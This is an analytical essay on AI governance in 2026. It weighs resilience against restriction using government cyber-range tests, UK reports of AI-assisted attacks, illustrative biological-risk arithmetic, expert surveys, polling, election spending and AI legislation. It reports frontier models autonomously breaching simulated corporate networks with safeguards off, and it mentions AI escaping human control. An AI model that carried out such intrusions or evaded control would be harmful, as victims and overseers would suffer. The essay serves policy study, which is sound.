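Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. They see no equivalent for AI. The main techniques are public knowledge, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the AI capabilities available to the public are at most a few months behind the best.

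Kapoor and Narayanan may be too quick to dismiss how far hardware limits who can train AI. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. But copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so controlling chips is little use once someone has published the model. They also warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat a policy that depended on controlling a handful of companies.

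Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue that enforcement would have to keep expanding. If the government licensed only the leading companies' models, criminals could turn to open models, so the government would have to restrict those too. It might then have to limit customers' online access to capable models, or researchers' freedom to move between countries. The next powerful digital technology would lead to the same demands for restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of restrictions to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

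Their own history gives only mixed support to this fear. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials rolled those restrictions back, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Ordinary politics and law reversed the overreach in both cases. The surveillance that the FBI built up after terrorists began using dynamite supports the fear better, because those powers grew and stayed.

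Defences have the advantage of working regardless of who attacks. A hospital that fixes a flaw in its software is safer from a foreign government, a criminal with an open model and a teenager with no AI. Several defences can also make up for one another's failures. If an attack has to get past five defences that each stop 60 per cent of attempts, and they fail independently, only about 1 per cent of attacks (0.4⁵) succeed. A single barrier that stops 95 per cent of attacks lets 5 per cent through, and if it breaks, it lets them all through. However, the five defences may not fail independently, because an AI system that is good at finding flaws may be good at finding them in all five.

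Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars of damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, fixed flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. For years, some of the testing tools have been finding flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could use these tools for free, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

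They also accept some restriction, though they reject it as the main defence. Testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare, and they say that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

### Seven months of progress in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

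AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and, unlike earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models beat it the first time AISI tested them, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

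| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but even that would be a remarkable change from April. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

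The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave the model a head start. Real systems are still difficult for these models. The testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's success rate on hard challenges as 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category.

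The low cost may matter as much as the success rate. At $168 an attempt, an attacker with an unrestricted model of this kind could try to break into 1,000 companies for about $168,000. If real defenders stopped 99 attempts out of 100, each successful break-in would still cost less than $17,000.

### How much a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that open models are only months behind has held up fairly well. In 2025 AISI found that open models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and in early 2026 it found a smaller gap. It warned that the smaller gap might not hold for the larger jumps that came afterwards. If the gap returned to 6 to 10 months, open models would match Claude Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between May and September 2027.

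However, a lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that an AI system can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model 6 months behind the best one can handle tasks only about 40 per cent as long, and a model 10 months behind can handle tasks less than a quarter as long.

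Restrictions could therefore limit most criminals to systems well behind the best ones, but could not keep any particular ability from them for long. Their value depends on how defenders use the delay. A software company can fix many flaws in six months, but a school district with old computers and no security staff probably can't do much in that time unless somebody pays for the work.

### The attacks that criminals actually made

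Evidence from real attacks is more favourable to resilience. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running software designed for authorized security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

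None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new. The NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Tighter limits on the newest closed models would not have stopped the attackers from using open ones, though they might have hindered the resellers if companies had checked their customers more carefully.

Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and the models still got in, which makes this less reassuring. The two findings are consistent, because the NCSC was describing attacks that criminals had already made, mostly with weaker tools, while AISI was testing models without the safeguards that restrain ordinary users. The NCSC also found that current AI attacks are easy to detect, and Zero Energy had nobody watching for them. A security team might have stopped some of the 12 successful runs, though the NCSC warns that future tools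 may be harder to detect. The NCSC changed its tone after the AISI results. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* describes the progress of these models as changing the risk calculation for every organization.

It is also unclear whether AI will help defenders as much as the older testing tools did. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed out that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in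 the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's machine, while a hospital could harm patients if it let an agent crash one of its machines.

Restriction can make this imbalance worse. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, complains that the limits companies build into their best models hinder security teams responding to live attacks, while criminals use models without any limits. Bianco was writing for Cisco, which sells security products, but the problem is real. A defender's request to analyse malicious code can look much the same as an attacker's. Giving approved defenders fuller access would help, but someone would have to decide whom to approve.

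The attacks since September also make a restriction somewhat less extraordinary. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks of an extraordinary restriction is that a government acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, and that is no longer quite true for AI-assisted hacking. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar argument about AI regulation in general. He used to think that companies should mainly have to disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that lawmakers could write narrower rules once the risks became clearer. In 2026 he wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and called for binding regulation. Restrictions would still burden many honest users, which is another of the three marks.

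Cyber defences will never be complete. If 95 per cent of a country's 20,000 schools followed the NCSC's advice, 1,000 would not, and attackers could search for all of them with cheap automated tools. Successful attacks would be miserable for those schools but nowhere near a global catastrophe, and most could recover. An attack that shut down power across a continent would be much worse, but engineers could still begin repairs. Resilience suits this kind of danger because many failures are survivable and defenders can learn from each one.

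### Biological attacks

The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. The risk requires only that AI make it easier to design and produce a dangerous germ, not that AI have goals of its own, and the essay says that leading models already help. It argues that a world where anyone with a computer could engineer a weapon deadlier than a nuclear bomb would not be normal, however slowly businesses adopted AI. It accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of failing to face this in their original essay.

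In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker needs more than information. Making a germ, for example, also takes materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can strengthen defences now, without controlling AI, by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI.

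To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting the design right, a 20 per cent chance of obtaining the materials, a 20 per cent chance of producing the germ and a 50 per cent chance of releasing it effectively.

Without AI: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 per cent

AI raises the chance of a correct design to 90 per cent: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.8 per cent

Better screening cuts the chance of obtaining materials to 2 per cent: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 per cent

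AI also coaches the attacker in the laboratory, raising the chance of production to 60 per cent: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54 per cent

Good screening can cancel out a large increase in knowledge, but only if it stops nine in ten of the orders that would previously have got through. If AI also helps with practical skills, the risk ends up at nearly three times its starting level. Screening is also a chokepoint, and it would work less well if machines that make DNA became common.

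The bigger difference from hacking is that the damage is harder to undo when a defence fails. A company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can recall a contagious germ, and even the COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. Delaying public access to a dangerous ability by a few months is therefore more valuable here than Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies. Suppose that once an ability became public, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody would use it to kill 10 million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths a year. A six-month delay would save 5,000 lives on average, even if governments did nothing useful with the time. It would also hold up medical research that used the same ability, which could also lead to deaths.

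For biology, it makes sense to want both restrictions on AI and stronger defences. A company that withheld detailed help with dangerous germs would place little burden on most customers, but better screening would still be necessary because people could use open models instead and hostile governments could get round the company's limits. The LessWrong author accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about resilience may hold despite the criticism, and even suggests that they are right because AI is abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The choice between policies seems to depend less on whether AI is called normal than Thompson supposes.

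All of this concerns people who misuse AI. Resilience would work less well against an AI system that permanently escaped human control, because recovery might be impossible.

### What 272 experts expected

The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some idea of how much experts think ordinary measures would achieve. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, the worst being "catastrophic".

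If organizations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of at least 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five still had at least that chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The chance stayed above 5 per cent for all 24.

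For weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to Thompson's worries, the average fell from 21 to 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and the ones their experts had in mind could have included restrictions. The fall therefore does not show that ordinary means would remove almost half the danger, or that the rest requires something stronger.

The percentages are averages of opinions, so they can describe a view that nobody holds. If 80 experts put a risk at 2 per cent and 20 put it at 98 per cent, the average is about 21 per cent. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and they describe the figures as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". As few as 34 people rated some risks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than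 other experts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

Combining the figures would also be a mistake. If the eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are probably connected. Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

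The results also provide little evidence about extinction, because the survey's thresholds were so low. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3 per cent of annual American GDP, and 1 million deaths is about one person in 8,200 worldwide. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they found that some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. The top level had no upper limit, so an expert who gave it 20 points might have been thinking of a very bad wave of fraud or of the end of humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite a separate forecasting tournament whose participants put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly 3 per cent this century.

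The experts agreed more about who should act. They gave most of the responsibility to governments and the companies that build general-purpose models, and thought users and the public were the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues point out that competing companies also face a free-rider problem over safety. This is a reason not to leave restriction to the companies, although it does not show which restrictions a government should choose.

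### Whether governments can build the defences

Governments have to do more to build resilience than to restrict AI. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and someone has to get warnings and practical help to thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States is bad at this, after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both their camp and its opponents support, such as independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

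Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains much of the appeal of restriction. A president can impose it alone, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive wide powers over private industry. Placing the burden on the companies that create the risk is also satisfying. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking, since the country will need it for the next dangerous technology too.

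Their concession weakens their case more than they admit, because a fair comparison has to include the chance that each policy will be adopted. Suppose strong defences would prevent 50 per cent of the harm from AI misuse, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that the government will build them. The expected reduction in harm is 15 per cent. A restriction that would prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, but has a 75 per cent chance of adoption, gives the same expected reduction. But restriction also needs competence, since an office that licensed AI models would have to judge them correctly and keep up with systems that improve every few months.

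Britain's experience suggests that the problem goes beyond Congress. Nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen would have failed against organizations that followed its advice. Many organizations still don't follow it, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that governments that keep putting off this work will be forced into harsher, less effective restrictions.

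## How public concern about AI becomes law or fails to

Kapoor and Narayanan want AI policy to go through the usual elections, hearings and legislatures, and 2026 was a serious test of that process in the United States. Polls found broad support for slowing AI down, dozens of towns voted on data centres, and AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the midterm elections. By early December, Congress had not passed a law requiring anyone to test the most capable AI models for safety.

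### What people tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and most of them thought AI was developing too fast. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

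Two other pollsters got similar results. The table combines the AP-NORC figures with those from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
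| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI in the U.S. developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

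Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was still almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, so this opinion seems fairly firm. Most of those who said they were not sure may otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow, though the polls were also seven months apart.

Question wording matters more for general attitudes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

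Quinnipiac also asked what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. This is strong support for restraint, but opponents of a real bill would spend a month telling the public that restraint would hand the lead to China, and the respondents had not just been through such a campaign.

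### Concern without votes

People can be very worried about a danger and still vote on something else. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

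So only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue. The other 4 per cent who ranked AI near the top presumably worried about something else, such as their jobs. Both figures are approximate because of rounding. A politician who looked only at the 27 per cent would greatly overestimate how many votes a promise to prevent extinction could win.

The poll came before AI companies' public warnings in September, so concern about AI may have mattered more by November, but most voters still put other issues first. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press's survey of midterm voters, about four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

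Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party would do a good job. A party could try to win over that last group with a popular law, or it could decide that it would gain nothing from the issue, particularly if the law would anger rich donors.

### Voting on data centres

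Voters in some places could act on AI directly. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and went against the data centres in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five other towns approved outright bans. Some of the seven votes in Illinois were only advisory.

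These results are weak evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk, because voters had more immediate complaints. Trapnell lists noise and the data centers' use of electricity, water and land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over utility bills and pollution. A resident could welcome superintelligence and still reasonably vote against a noisy data center nearby.

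Organizers also choose where to hold such votes, and they are likely to pick towns where they expect to win. Even so, winning 40 of 41 is remarkable, and the sentiment extended beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

The contrast between data centres and extinction fits earlier findings about floods and levees. The harm from a data centre is visible and local, and people can vote to stop it without having to trust a politician. But a local ban does very little to limit AI, because a company blocked in one town can build in the next, and a model trained there will be no safer.

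Candidates also campaigned against data centres, and several won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the issue helped shape key races. Its effect is hard to measure because Democrats did well nationally, winning both houses of Congress, and some of these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres.

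This anger could open a policy window for people worried about catastrophe, but it could equally produce laws that satisfy voters without reducing the danger. For example, ending the Texas tax exemption would save the state a projected $3.3 billion but would not stop anyone from using AI to design a pathogen.

### Campaign money

Much of the AI industry's election spending went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks.

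Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm together, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The industry is therefore somewhat divided over regulation, although people with a financial interest in the rules largely fund both networks.

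The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent in primaries.

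Bores lost, even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for the policy. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, may have hoped to frighten other legislators out of writing similar laws, but Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

The industry did no better in November. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which was the most they spent on any competitive general election race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported in close races also lost.

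The combined record of AI and cryptocurrency groups looks even worse. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side they supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November. However, more than two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto groups, so the losses are weak evidence about AI money in particular.

Win rates can also mislead in the other direction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Spending on safe seats hardly affects who gets elected, but it may buy the gratitude of people who will sit in Congress for years. The Republican congressman Thomas Massie was referring to this when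 he said that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

That kind of influence would show up after the election rather than in its results, in a hearing that a committee chair never schedules or a clause that disappears from a draft. The poor results of 2026 may have weakened the threat, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to spend $8 million on each of two more candidates like Bores.

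### What is law and what is only proposed

Most binding rules on catastrophic AI risk come from two American states and the European Union, while Congress has so far produced only proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents |
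| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025, with duties from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Proposed in the House | Publish a safety framework, while state laws on AI development lapse for three years |
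| Lieu–Moran bill | Proposed in the House | Build in a means of shutting models down, which the government could order them to use |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed in the Senate | Take part in a federal testing programme |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed in both chambers | Stop advanced development, with a ban on superintelligence |

California's law has modest penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about an eighth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores. The act also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. This is sensible because the law defines covered models by the computing power used to train them, and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less. The legislature would still have to adopt any change.

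Both state laws became milder before enactment. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing.

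A pessimist would say that lobbying removed the parts that mattered. A good argument for the milder laws is that California's government did not know in 2024 what a reasonable safety test would look like, and that published frameworks and incident reports could help it find out. That argument gets weaker each year that nobody uses the reports to write stricter rules.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the act. Its separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025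 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

The American bills differ greatly in ambition. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require roughly what California already does, including a public statement on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Trahan says it should "just be the start". A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain warning signs, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

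By Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks, the Sanders–Casar bill would be precautionary and would burden honest users, but it would not bypass normal governance.

### Why Congress has not acted

President Trump has opposed most regulation of AI companies. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He softened somewhat in early November and said he didn't mind guardrails that kept the country ahead of China. But later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

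Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but the president can still veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten ordinary vetoes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push lawmakers towards light regulation and welcomes that.

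Supporters of stronger rules could get around this by attaching a provision to a bill the president needs, as Congress did with its 2022 requirement for a report on catastrophic risks, or by persuading enough Republicans. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, already wants the Energy Department to test advanced models and assess the danger of losing control of them. In the AP-NORC poll, 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

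A second dispute is over state AI laws. Congress can override state law, but the president cannot do so alone. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself did not cancel any of them. Congress has been reluctant to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

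The Obernolte–Trahan bill would give companies one national rule instead of fifty, and people in every state would get some protection. But it would probably suspend California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and if Congress passed it early in 2027, the RAISE Act would have applied for only a few months. Some AI safety advocates oppose the bill for this reason. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee in 2026, also rejects overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

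Committees add their own difficulties. In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill they had not yet published. Ted Cruz, then chairman of the Commerce Committee, was also involved, but Cantwell was not part of the talks. John Barrasso, another Republican leader, said he saw no solution ready for a vote.

The bills would give AI oversight to different departments. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Livermore noticed in 2022 that advanced AI had no obvious lead agency, and four years later Congress still had not picked one. Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the Commerce Department has a centre that evaluates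 AI models, but it belongs to an agency that develops voluntary standards and does not regulate.

Some members want to fix these problems before the next fight over a bill. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, and that a bipartisan group of three representatives is starting a House caucus on AI safety. Baird wants a commission that would make its first report within six months, and cites the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. That commission is a discouraging precedent on speed, because Congress created it in November 2002 and enacted its main recommendations in December 2004, more than three years after the attacks.

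Every bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they will need new committee hearings and, in some cases, new partners.

### Laws and models at different speeds

Lawmaking is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, an average gap of about 3.5 months. Anthropic and its competitors also released other models during that time, so 3.5 months is a generous estimate of how long lawmakers have before the next important system.

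| Law | Proposed | Duties or fines began | Time | Release gaps of 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 3 |
| SB 53, counting from the vetoed bill | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | 7 |
| EU AI Act, fines for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 18 |

New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months by the time companies must obey it. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks become about six times as long in 12 months and 26 times as long in 22.

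The EU's AI Act shows how technology can overtake a bill before it becomes law. The European Commission's first draft, published in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models because few people then thought of AI as one system that could do almost anything. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while the bill was still under negotiation. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models before the act passed, so the slow process at least left time to correct the draft.

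However, a law doesn't have to be updated for every new model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, and that duty applies to next year's models without a new vote. Building codes similarly last for decades while architects keep designing new buildings. Slow lawmaking becomes a serious problem when a law names particular dangers or thresholds, or when a new ability appears that no existing duty covers.

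Legislatures can also move much faster after a shock, as Congress did with the Patriot Act. An AI disaster might produce a law just as quickly, probably based on an existing draft, which is a good reason to debate the Obernolte–Trahan and Lieu–Moran bills now.

### What companies do in the meantime

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued in September that AI companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, without the government telling them to. Anthropic soon provided a small test of this idea by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

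The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Other companies also had no duty to wait, and if one of them reaches a dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay makes little difference.

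Six weeks of security work might also stop someone from stealing the model, which would matter even if the delay did not postpone dangerous capabilities. But outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic achieves in that time, and the company can end the delay whenever it chooses.

Newsweek reports that Amodei would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but thinks this unlikely. He prefers strong regulation in democracies, combined with limits on chip exports to keep China from catching up, and does not claim that one company's restraint is enough. His proposal and Johnson's lead to opposite conclusions about Congress. If the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, Johnson's version of self-policing would need nearly all the leading companies to slow down together, and each would have a strong reason to cheat.

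### What success would look like

Anyone judging ordinary politics by its handling of AI should choose a standard before knowing the result. Otherwise they can count any new statute as a success or any delay as a failure, depending on whether they already supported or doubted ordinary politics.

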